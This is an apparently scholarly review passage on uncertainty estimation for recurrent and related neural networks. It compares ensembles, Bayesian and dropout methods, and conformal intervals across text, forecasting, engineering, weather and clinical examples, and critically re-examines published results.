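Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so networks that start far apart usually end in different low-loss regions. A large distance between their final weights doesn't show that they compute different functions, since reordering the hidden units also moves the weights a long way without changing the function. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions, counting how often two trained image classifiers chose different classes. Networks from different starts disagreed much more than networks saved at different points of one training run, which mostly agreed.

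Fort and colleagues also sampled new networks around a single trained one, using dropout, random directions, and Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training. To compare methods fairly, they divided each sample's rate of disagreement with the original network by its error rate. For example, a sample that misclassifies 10% of images and disagrees with the original on 5% scores 0.5. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks were more diverse than any of these samples, and the difference grew on harder tasks. However, Fort and colleagues did not fit the Gaussians, which resembled SWAG, by maximising the ELBO, and they tested no recurrent networks.

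Ensemble members seem to separate early in training. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Frankle and colleagues found an early point after which copies of one network stay in the same region, even when trained on differently ordered data. The loss then stays low along a straight line between their weights. Even separate regions aren't completely isolated, because earlier studies had found curved low-loss paths between them. The functions change along these paths, so a sampler that could follow one would find some of the variety found in an ensemble.

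### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, while *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) discusses them in Bayesian terms. The Bayesian argument is that the posterior has many peaks and an ensemble covers several of them. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, cites work suggesting that variational methods tend to cover only one peak.

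In the two small examples from the first section, an ensemble captures the spread between the posterior's peaks but misses the spread around each peak. In the hidden-state example, training from a positive start leads to the peak at 1.87, and from a negative start to the one at −1.87. On the new input 0, 1, 0, a large ensemble's predictions have a variance of 3.5, close to the exact posterior's 3.3, while a Gaussian around one peak gives 0.07. With five members, there is a one in sixteen chance that all land on the same peak, and then the ensemble shows no uncertainty. The one-weight series has only one peak, so with weight decay every member ends at 0.5 and the ensemble has no spread, although the posterior's standard deviation is 0.10.

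An ensemble also weights each peak by the share of random starts that lead to it, which need not match its posterior probability.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give a different reason not to treat ensembles as Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and shifts probability towards it as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can be better if none of them is correct. A good test score is therefore no evidence that an ensemble approximates the posterior. Agreement with HMC is better evidence, and by that measure the ensemble in Izmailov and colleagues' image experiment approximated the posterior at least as well as SGLD and the mean-field Gaussian, which were designed to do so.

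### Reversed text

The main experiments on text in this section date from 2017 to 2022, before current language models, but they are useful for comparing methods on similar LSTMs.

Fortunato and colleagues reversed the Penn Treebank test text, about 80,000 words, and measured how much the average entropy of the next-word predictions rose:

| Network | Rise in entropy (nats per word) |
|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, ten weight draws | about 0.67 |
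| Bayes by Backprop, mean weights | just under 0.65 |
| Dropout, switched off for prediction | below 0.62 |
| MC dropout | below 0.58 |

They take a larger rise in entropy from ordinary to reversed text as a sign of better calibration. But entropy depends only on the predictions, not on which words actually follow, so a network could also increase the rise by becoming too certain about ordinary text. Their figures suggest some overconfidence of this kind. With mean weights, entropy was 4.48 nats on reversed text, which implies about 3.83 on ordinary text. The network's perplexity of 75.5 corresponds to a loss of 4.32 nats. In a calibrated network the entropy and the loss would match on average, so this one was too certain by about half a nat per word.

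Total entropy also combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The mean weights alone produced nearly all of the rise in entropy, so it would count as aleatoric under the standard split. But training on reversed English could remove the rise, because reversed English is as predictable as ordinary English to a model trained on it. Mutual information would measure the disagreement between the ten draws, but Fortunato and colleagues don't report it.

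Reversed text is also an easy test, because almost every pair of neighbouring words is in the wrong order and even a table of word-pair counts would be enough to detect it. Grammatical text on an unfamiliar subject would be harder to detect. An average over 80,000 words also can't show whether entropy would identify a single strange sentence. Even on reversed text, the network's predictions had much lower entropy than the 6.33 nats of a forecast based on word frequencies alone.

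### Posts from unfamiliar newsgroups

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used more realistic text. They trained a small LSTM with 32 hidden units to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups by topic, and it reached 95.5% accuracy. Then they gave it posts from ten other newsgroups and unrelated sentences from a large language-modelling corpus.

An ensemble of ten LSTMs had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar text. It was the only method with consistently higher entropy on posts from the other newsgroups. Temperature scaling, which divides the softmax scores by a single temperature, barely raised uncertainty on those posts.

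LSTMs with dropout or a Gaussian distribution on the output layer alone made more confident mistakes than an ordinary LSTM, especially on the unrelated sentences. One likely reason is that the lower layers had already turned unfamiliar text into a hidden state resembling a familiar one, which a distribution over output weights can't correct. Ovadia and colleagues report that variational inference over all the weights was difficult to get working on LSTMs, so the experiment doesn't include a full Bayes by Backprop network.

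The unfamiliar posts belonged to none of the ten topics, so every answer was wrong and the right response was to decline. Strictly, then, this was not a test of calibration under shift. The ensemble also averaged ten networks, while the other random methods averaged only five passes. In image tests, Ovadia and colleagues found that larger single networks didn't match the ensemble and that five members gave most of its benefit, but they describe no such checks for the LSTM. The ranking of methods can change with the task, and variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits.

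### Random transitions between states

ST-τ, the network of Wang and colleagues that moves at random between hidden states, learns $k$ reference states $s_1, \dots, s_k$. At each step, an LSTM computes a provisional hidden state and compares it with each of them, which gives the scores $\theta_{t,i}$. The network then adds random noise $\gamma_i$ to the log scores and replaces the hidden state with a weighted average:

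$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\big((\log \theta_{t,i} + \gamma_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \theta_{t,j} + \gamma_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, s_i.$$

The noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution so that picking the state with the largest noisy score is the same as sampling a state with probability proportional to $\theta_{t,i}$. The temperature $\tau$ is learned during training. Raising it blends the states more, and at low values nearly all the weight is on one state.

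Wang and colleagues compared this with an ordinary LSTM, Bayes by Backprop, MC dropout with shared masks, and ten separately trained LSTMs. The tasks were judging film reviews from IMDB and sorting recorded heartbeats into five types. All figures are percentages, and the ECE after the arrow follows temperature scaling:

| Method | Film reviews, error | Film reviews, ECE | Heartbeats, error | Heartbeats, ECE |
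|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 10.42 | 3.64 → 1.19 | 1.40 | 0.78 → 0.30 |
| Ten LSTMs | 10.56 | 3.45 → 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.72 → 0.22 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 10.84 | 2.10 → 0.63 | 4.69 | 0.54 → 0.36 |
| MC dropout | 10.56 | 3.41 → 2.34 | 1.51 | 0.80 → 0.27 |
| ST-τ | 10.95 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 2.12 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

Before temperature scaling, ST-τ had the lowest ECE on both tasks. Afterwards, Bayes by Backprop had the lowest ECE on film reviews, and ST-τ had the highest on heartbeats. Much of ST-τ's advantage was therefore an overall correction to confidence, which temperature scaling can also provide by fitting one extra number after training. Bayes by Backprop gained only a little in calibration, and it made more than three times as many errors on heartbeats as the ordinary LSTM.

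In the row for ten LSTMs, Wang and colleagues seem to have averaged the networks' scores rather than their predictions, so the row probably doesn't describe an ensemble. Its errors are slightly higher than a single LSTM's, whereas averaging predictions usually lowers them. They also list a spread of 1.47 points for its ECE on film reviews, but the averaged prediction of ten networks has only one ECE.

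They then mixed the film reviews with reviews of consumer products and used the probability of the most likely class to tell them apart. ST-τ had an AUROC of 0.845, the ensemble 0.844, dropout 0.806, the ordinary LSTM 0.773 and Bayes by Backprop 0.720. When they used the variance between passes instead, the ensemble scored 0.840, while ST-τ fell to 0.765 with the same ten states and reached 0.828 with a hundred. In a second test, the unfamiliar inputs were film reviews from another collection, and ST-τ scored 0.810 and the ensemble 0.796. These reviews had the same subject and required the same judgement, so high uncertainty about them isn't necessarily desirable.

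### Three languages and limited data

Ulmer and colleagues compared more methods, on tasks where labelled data are scarce. The networks learned to identify the intent of English voice commands with 10,000 to 15,000 training examples, to find names in Danish news text with 1,000 to 4,000 sentences, and to label parts of speech in Finnish with 5,000 to 10,000 sentences. They were then tested on unfamiliar inputs: English commands outside the known categories, Danish tweets, and a Finnish mixture of hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry.

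They trained the LSTMs from scratch, with ten in each ensemble, and fine-tuned versions of BERT, a transformer already trained on large amounts of text. One version used MC dropout. Another, DDU, also fits a Gaussian mixture to the network's internal features to judge whether an input is familiar. Each cell gives English, Danish and Finnish in that order, for the largest training sets. ACE is the adaptive calibration error, and $\tau$ is the correlation between uncertainty and loss for single predictions on familiar text:

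| Method | Accuracy | ACE | AUROC for unfamiliar text | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 / 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.16 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.50 / 0.29 |
| Bayes by Backprop LSTM | 0.59 / 0.93 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.86 / 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.53 / 0.00 |
| MC dropout LSTM | – / 0.90 / 0.27 | – / 0.26 / 0.27 | – / 0.60 / 0.51 | – / 0.23 / 0.00 |
| ST-τ LSTM | – / 0.92 / 0.76 | – / 0.24 / 0.20 | – / 0.54 / 0.62 | – / 0.50 / 0.31 |
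| LSTM ensemble | 0.81 / 0.95 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.44 / 0.29 |
| BERT, MC dropout | 0.45 / 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.42 / 0.14 |
| BERT, DDU | 0.79 / 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.56 / 0.39 |

The ensemble was the most accurate LSTM method in all three languages, and the best at detecting unfamiliar text in English and Finnish. In Danish, Bayes by Backprop had a higher AUROC than the ensemble, but its AUROC varied by 0.17 between runs. Each AUROC and $\tau$ is the best score from several uncertainty measures, which favours methods with erratic results.

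Training failure almost certainly explains the Finnish accuracy of 0.27. A network that gives every word the same tag and is right 27% of the time has an F-score of 0.43 for that tag and zero for the others. The average over 16 tags is 0.03, which is what Ulmer and colleagues report for both the Bayes by Backprop and dropout LSTMs. The AUROC of 0.51 and $\tau$ of zero also fit a network whose output does not depend on its input.

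Bayes by Backprop probably did poorly on Finnish because of its starting values. Ulmer and colleagues list an initial $\rho$ of 0.1124 for Finnish, which is outside their stated search range, compared with −7 for English and −6 for Danish. After the softplus function, the initial standard deviation of the weights is 0.75 for Finnish, 0.0009 for English and 0.0025 for Danish. With 650 inputs of typical size 0.5, the noise in the Finnish weights alone would give each gate's input a standard deviation of almost 10, leaving most gates fully open or shut at random. If the listed value is correct, the comparison is weak evidence of how a properly trained Bayesian LSTM would perform.

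The dropout and ST-τ LSTMs never converged on English, and the Bayes by Backprop LSTM kept collapsing partway through training on English until Ulmer and colleagues shortened the run. On Danish, the Bayes by Backprop LSTM's accuracy of 0.93 is misleading because most words aren't names. Its average F-score over the categories was 0.07, compared with 0.33 for the ensemble.

The calibration figures need even more caution. The failed Finnish Bayes by Backprop LSTM has the lowest ACE in its language, much as the forecaster who always gave a 50% chance of rain had an ECE of zero. The single LSTM's probabilities also seem to contain an error. Its 95% prediction sets contained all 16 Finnish tags every time, while the ensemble's contained 3.5 on average. Averaging such LSTMs can't produce smaller sets, because if no 15 tags together reach 95% under any member, none can under the average. The ensemble's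 apparent improvement in ACE over the single LSTM is therefore unreliable.

More training data helped the BERT models most, while the LSTMs changed little. But on Danish tweets, uncertainty tracked loss best in networks trained on the least data. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a pretrained model forget features that would have helped it recognise unfamiliar text. They conclude that LSTMs give more reliable uncertainty than BERT on such text. In Danish, $\tau$ for DDU fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets, while the ensemble's stayed at about 0.45. However, there were only 109 tweets, and in Finnish DDU still had a higher $\tau$ on unfamiliar text than the ensemble, at 0.26 compared with 0.19.

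Sentences with higher average uncertainty tended to have lower loss for the ensemble and most other methods. For the ensemble, $\tau$ between uncertainty and loss was −0.19 in Danish and −0.28 in Finnish. A system that asked a person to check its most uncertain sentences would therefore tend to miss the ones with the highest loss. Ulmer thinks a few extreme word scores may distort the averages.

In Toure and Stephens's (2026) more recent film-review experiment with transformers, the ordinary ensemble also had a better NLL than the single Bayesian networks.

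## Uncertainty in forecasting and decisions

Forecasting adds two difficulties that the text tasks mostly lacked. Errors can build up over a rollout, and numerical outcomes need their own noise model. Forecasts are also usually made to inform a decision, so the value of computing weight uncertainty depends on whether it changes that decision.

### River flow

Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2022), in *Variational Bayesian dropout with a Gaussian prior for recurrent neural networks*, predicted daily river flow from rainfall in a partly urban coastal catchment in North Carolina. They applied MC dropout to a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a network of gated recurrent units, and added a Gaussian noise term for the input data. Combining the two considerably improved the predictive log-likelihood. The LSTM and the gated recurrent network did better than the Sacramento soil moisture accounting model,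 a standard hydrological model.

The comparison with the Sacramento model mainly tests the choice of network. The gain in log-likelihood is more relevant to uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the predicted spread is right on flood days. River flow is very uneven, and its errors tend to grow with the flow. Suppose the flow is 10 cubic metres per second on 95% of days and 200 on the rest, with errors whose standard deviation is always a fifth of the flow. A single Gaussian noise level fitted to all the errors has a standard deviation of 9.2. Its 90% intervals cover almost every ordinary day but only 29% of flood days, although average coverage is 96%. Noise added to the inputs can produce a wider spread at high flow, since the network may amplify it, but that spread won't necessarily match the errors.

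### Buildings in earthquakes and storms

Engineers who assess a building simulate its response to thousands of possible earthquakes or storms, and each simulation is slow. Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, train an LSTM to imitate the simulator. The LSTM takes the history of ground shaking or wind load as input and outputs the history of the building's movement. They first shorten these sequences with wavelets and reduce the number of variables by describing the movement as a combination of a few typical deformation patterns.

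In this set-up, the load and the building's properties together determine the response, so all the randomness is in the inputs and the output needs no noise term. Earlier networks of this kind represented only the variation between loads. Sapkota and colleagues also draw random values for uncertain properties of the building, such as those of its materials, and feed them in at every step. Dropout masks provide the epistemic uncertainty and add almost no computation to training.

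For each mask, an engineer can estimate the probability of failure by running the network on many loads and buildings and counting how often the movement exceeds a safety limit. These estimates can differ enormously between masks when failure is rare, because a small error in the network can then change the probability by a large factor. Suppose peak movement varies between earthquakes with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the limit is 2. A mask that gives an average peak of 0.8 implies a failure probability of 0.003%, while one that gives 1.2 implies 0.4%, about 120 times as much.

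Sapkota and colleagues report that their networks accurately reproduce strongly nonlinear responses and that the dropout spread reflects the quality of the predictions. They attribute the spread to finite data and training effort. But the spread from a fixed dropout rate does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate. It also doesn't account for detail lost in the compression, because that loss is the same for every dropout mask. The simulator can compute the correct response to any new load, which allows a strict test of whether the dropout bounds are wide enough, based on the share of correct responses that fall inside them.

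### Materials with known noise

The best test of a split between noise and ignorance uses data with known noise. Yi, Ferreira and Bessa (2025), in *Single- to Multi-Fidelity History-Dependent Learning with Uncertainty Quantification and Disentanglement*, created such data by simulating a soft composite, an elastic-plastic material filled with elastic particles. Their network takes 100 steps of strain (deformation) and predicts the stress at each step. It needs memory because plastic deformation is permanent, so the same strain can produce different stresses depending on earlier deformation.

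A large piece of the composite always responds in the same way, but the response of a small piece varies with the random positions of its particles. This variation is the noise. Repeating each test simulation 100 times with new particle positions shows how large it is at every step.

The training method comes from Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*. It has three steps:

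1. Train a recurrent network to predict the mean, with a constant noise level.
2. Hold the mean fixed and train another recurrent network to predict the noise variance.
3. Hold the noise variance fixed and sample the weights of the mean network from their posterior, using preconditioned SGLD and a standard Gaussian prior.

The second and third steps can then alternate. Training the mean and variance together with the Gaussian NLL is awkward because of its gradients,

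$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

For a network trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, an error of 0.2 and a predicted variance of 1 give gradients of size 0.2 with respect to the predicted mean and 0.48 with respect to the variance. With a predicted variance of 0.01, the sizes are 20 and 150. A network that fits one training point perfectly can also lower its loss without limit by shrinking the variance there.

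Yi and Bessa avoid this by fitting the variance network to the squared errors $r = (y - \mu)^2$. If the mean is correct and the noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, then $r$ follows a Gamma distribution whose mean is $s^2$. The network outputs the distribution's shape $a$ and rate $b$, and the noise variance is $a/b$.

The noise estimate is reliable only if the predicted mean is correct. If the true noise variance is 1 and the mean is off by 0.5, the squared errors average 1.25, so the variance network overestimates the noise. If the mean network has overfitted, its training errors are too small and so is the noise estimate. Alternating the steps can reduce both problems. To decide when to stop, the method picks the round with the highest "log marginal likelihood", but it calculates this by averaging the likelihood of the data over the posterior, whereas the marginal likelihood $p(D)$ is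 an average over the prior. Averaging over the posterior uses the training data twice, so it can favour a round that has overfitted.

The results are nevertheless among the most convincing for a recurrent weight distribution. As the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 strain paths, the epistemic intervals narrowed, while the noise estimate hardly changed after about 800 paths, as should happen when the noise is constant across training sets. In one set-up, with 2,000 paths from a fast approximate simulator, the 95% epistemic intervals contained the true mean response 94.9% of the time. This is a stricter test than coverage of noisy outcomes, because the noise term does not widen the intervals. However, the steps within a path are closely related. If 100 test paths amount to 100 independent cases, the standard error of the 94.9% figure is about two percentage points.

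Coverage was worse when the strain went 25% beyond the training range, even though the intervals widened there. An ordinary recurrent network was also slightly more accurate than the Bayesian one on these paths. When Yi and colleagues combined many quick simulations with a few accurate ones, the intervals were wide and coverage was high with ten accurate paths. With somewhat more, the intervals narrowed too quickly and coverage fell, then recovered towards 95% as more were added. An engineer with a moderate amount of data could therefore have been more overconfident than one with very little.

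This study compared the Bayesian recurrent network only with an ordinary recurrent network, which gives no intervals, so the results don't show whether an ensemble would have done as well.

### Weather from a pretrained network

The weather model of Hu and colleagues, introduced earlier, is a transformer rather than an LSTM-type network. It takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. A rollout applies the model repeatedly, carrying forward only the last two states and no learned hidden state. The model is relevant here because the effects of a fixed weight draw compound over a rollout, as they do in a recurrent network.

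They first trained an ordinary network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 28 kilometres. They then gave each weight an independent Gaussian, with a prior centred on its pretrained value:

$$p(w) = \prod_i N(w_i;\, w_i^{\text{pre}},\, \sigma_p^2), \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_q[\text{forecast error}] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Centring the prior on the weights of a trained network pulls the forecaster towards a network that already works, whereas a prior centred on zero would pull it towards a useless one. It isn't a prior in the strict sense if the same data are used to train the network and then to update the prior.

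The two constants largely determine how uncertain the weights look. If the forecast error has curvature $c$ in the direction of one weight, the loss is lowest when that weight has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{c + \beta/\sigma_p^2}.$$

The amount of data does not determine the spread of the weights in either the current version or an earlier one. The current version uses $\beta = 0.0001$ and $\sigma_p = 1$, so the term $\beta/\sigma_p^2$ is tiny and, for most values of $c$, doubling $\beta$ doubles the variance. The earlier version used the same $\beta$ with $\sigma_p = 0.0002$. If its loss had the same form, the term was 2,500, and any weight with a curvature well below that kept the standard deviation of 0.0002 that the researchers had chosen.

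The current version then trains the weight distribution further, together with a network that perturbs the atmospheric state, to minimise the CRPS of rollouts up to a day long. This should improve calibration, but it also pushes the spread of the weights towards whatever value makes the total spread match the errors. The spread of the weights may then partly represent errors in the initial state or details finer than the grid.

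The earlier version's tests show how the contribution of the weights changes with lead time. Hu and colleagues ran ensembles that varied only the weights, only the atmospheric state, or both. Their published errors and spread ratios give the variance of each restricted ensemble as a percentage of the variance when both changed. "Height" is that of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about 5.5 kilometres up, and "temperature" is measured two metres above the ground:

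| Lead time | Height, weights only | Height, state only | Temperature, weights only | Temperature, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 47% | 67% | 73% | 29% |
| 3 days | 48% | 59% | 74% | 33% |
| 5 days | 58% | 61% | 75% | 42% |
| 7 days | 71% | 67% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 days | 87% | 78% | 91% | 64% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the atmospheric state is the main source of forecast uncertainty at short range, and the weights are the main source at long range. This holds for height and wind, but for temperature the weights contributed more from the first day.

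By day ten the two percentages for height add up to 165%, because the atmosphere is chaotic and varying either the state or the weights can cause most of the growth in spread alone. Any small difference grows until the forecasts are almost as varied as the weather. In the variance split from the section on weight draws, the between-draw term would become small at long range, because once varying the state alone produces the full range of weather, every weight draw has nearly the same average forecast. The share due to the weights can therefore rise or fall with lead time, depending on how it is defined.

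Calibration was measured by dividing the ensemble's spread by the root-mean-square error of its average, a ratio that should be close to 1. With both sources, the ratio at ten days was between 0.94 and 0.99 for all six variables. At one day it was 1.10 for height, but 0.54 for temperature near the ground and about 0.6 for wind. If the errors were Gaussian, 90% intervals with a ratio of 0.54 would cover about 63% of outcomes. In the same tests, MC dropout gave too little spread and a Laplace approximation gave too much. GenCast, which generates forecasts by gradually removing noise from random fields, was slightly more accurate.

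The current version's results on tropical cyclones are weaker evidence about the weights than they might seem. Its better forecasts of storm intensity come from a separate small network that corrects the output, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that in 58 of 88 cyclones (66%), varying the weights predicted intensity better than varying the state in at least one forecast. If the two methods were equally likely to do better in each forecast, a cyclone with only two forecasts would meet this condition 75% of the time, so 66% is no evidence of an advantage for varying the weights.

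### Decisions about one patient

Equally accurate networks can lead to different treatment decisions for the same patient. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues compared ensembles of recurrent networks with several Bayesian ones on hospital records in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2020). Predictions for individual patients, and the best decisions based on them, varied considerably from one network to another. Measures that average over all patients, such as log-likelihood and calibration error, revealed little of this uncertainty. They also found that a distribution over the input embeddings alone could represent the uncertainty more efficiently than an ensemble.

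The hospital results given earlier, from the work on rank-1 factors, show how an average over patients can hide such disagreement. The ensemble's NLL was only 0.007 nats lower than a single LSTM's. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction is right, and half the networks give a certain patient a 5% risk of death while the other half give 45%. Averaging their predictions lowers the expected NLL for that patient by 0.155 nats. If one patient in 22 were like this and the networks agreed about everyone else, the overall NLL would fall by 0.007 nats, as observed.

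Suppose treatment does 4 units of good for a patient who would otherwise die and 1 unit of harm to a patient who would have survived anyway. The expected value of treating a patient whose risk of death is $p$ is $4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1$, so doctors should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. For the patient above, half of the networks recommend treatment and half don't, so the decision would depend on the random start of whichever network the hospital installed. The average risk is 25%, so treating is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.25.

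If the decision has to be made now, only that average matters. Another patient for whom every network gives 25% should get the same treatment. The disagreement matters if the doctor can find out more before deciding. A doctor who learned which half of the networks is right would treat only if the risk was 45%, which raises the expected value from 0.25 to 0.625. For the patient on whom the networks agree, learning which network is right would not raise the expected value. A hospital can therefore use epistemic uncertainty to choose which cases to refer for a second opinion, provided that the specialist knows something the training data didn't contain.

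### Control and exploration

Weight uncertainty can also change an action directly, as when a controller pushes a system towards zero without knowing how strongly it will respond:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + w\,u_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w \sim N(m, s^2).$$

The action $u_t$ with the lowest expected squared result is

$$u_t = -\frac{m}{m^2 + s^2}\, y_t.$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, this is $-y_t$. A controller that doesn't account for uncertainty would use $-2y_t$. Apart from the noise, the expected squared result is $0.5\,y_t^2$ for the cautious controller and $y_t^2$ for the other, so accounting for uncertainty halves this value. With $s = 0.1$, the reduction is only 4%. The formula for the action depends on $s$ but not on the noise variance, so the right action can't be calculated from the total uncertainty alone. This is a practical reason to separate the two kinds.

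However, caution slows learning. If $y_t$ is 3 and the noise variance is 1, the cautious action adds 9 to the precision of $w$, and the bolder action adds 36. A controller with many steps left may do better by exploring, which means accepting a worse result now to learn more.

Experiments show that weight uncertainty can help a program explore. In Gal and Ghahramani's test, a program that explored with dropout reached a given reward in a seventh of the training needed by one that made occasional random moves, though random moves are a weak baseline.

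Chua and colleagues obtained a larger gain with their ensemble of learned models. On a simulated running task, it matched the final performance of soft actor-critic with 8 times fewer samples and that of proximal policy optimisation with 125 times fewer. Those two methods learn no model of their surroundings, and much of the gain must come from having one at all, because a model lets a controller plan without trying every action.

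### Intervals without a weight distribution

A forecaster who needs only valid intervals has cheaper options. One is to have the network output quantiles directly. For the $\tau$-quantile $q$, training minimises

$$\max\{\tau\,(y - q),\; (\tau - 1)(y - q)\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the loss for an outcome above the prediction is 19 times the loss for one equally far below, so the expected loss is smallest when $q$ is the value that outcomes exceed 5% of the time. A network with outputs for $\tau = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.95$ gives a 90% interval in one pass, and the interval can widen during floods without assuming Gaussian noise. But training with this loss doesn't guarantee that the interval will contain 90% of new outcomes, and a network can overfit quantiles as easily as means.

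Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee by measuring errors on data held back from training. With $n$ held-back errors, it sorts their sizes and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the half-width of the interval. For 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th smallest. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning any order of the cases is equally likely, the interval covers the outcome with probability at least 90%, however inaccurate the network is.

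Successive values of a time series usually aren't exchangeable. *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankeviciute, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids this problem for recurrent networks when there are many separate series, such as one for each patient. It treats each series as a single case and covers the whole path by dividing the permitted miss rate among the steps, as in the earlier battery example. At a miss rate of $0.1/24$ per step, the method gives only infinite intervals if fewer than 239 series are held back.

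For one long series, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval. Because $\alpha_t$ can never go far below 0 or above 1, adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

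$$\Big|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for any series, including one that changes abruptly, but only over the long run. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the miss rate could be from about 1% to 19% over 1,000 steps, and is within one percentage point of 10% over 10,000 steps. The average can also hide a run of misses at the start of every heatwave. In a forecast several steps ahead, the correction is delayed until the outcome is observed.

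None of these methods shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the one-weight series with little data and a latest value of 3, noise contributed 1 to the forecast variance and uncertainty about the weight contributed 0.9, so the 90% interval extended 2.27 either side of the forecast. The interval would be the same if the weight were known exactly and the noise had variance 1.9. Collecting more data would narrow it to 1.72 either side in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second, and a method that uses only the errors can't distinguish the two cases in advance.

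Basic conformal intervals have the same width for every input. One calibrated on cases like that would cover only 51% of outcomes when the latest value was 10, where the weight matters more. Dividing each held-back error by the model's predicted standard deviation fixes this by letting the width vary with the input, provided the model gets the relative sizes right. A weight distribution and a conformal correction work well together because the weight draws determine which forecasts get wider intervals, and the held-back errors correct the overall scale. That correction includes any constant factor by which a mean-field Gaussian or a badly tuned $\beta$ has made the spread too small.

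### Passes per forecast

Predicting quantiles directly takes one pass through the network, as does a point forecast with a conformal interval. A deep ensemble of five networks takes five passes. Vuong's dropout forecasts of electricity use took 50, and the low-rank LSTM for Beijing's air quality took 150. In the structural application, 1,000 simulated earthquakes with 50 dropout masks each would take 50,000 runs of the LSTM. This is 50 times as much computation as a single network would need, though it may still be far less than the simulator needs.

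A 15-day weather forecast from Hu and colleagues consists of 48 rollouts of 60 steps each, which takes 2,880 passes of the main network. They report 0.54 minutes per rollout on one graphics processor. GenCast, which generates each step gradually, uses 39 passes for every 12-hour step, so 48 of its 15-day forecasts take 56,160 passes. Forecasting with repeated weight draws therefore takes more passes than a single forecast from one network, but far fewer than a method like GenCast.

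The number of draws also limits the coverage of intervals taken directly from them. A new draw falls between the smallest and largest of $S$ earlier ones with probability $(S-1)/(S+1)$, which is 67% for five draws, 78% for eight and 96% for 48. A 95% interval from five or eight networks therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the forecast's tails depend on that assumption.
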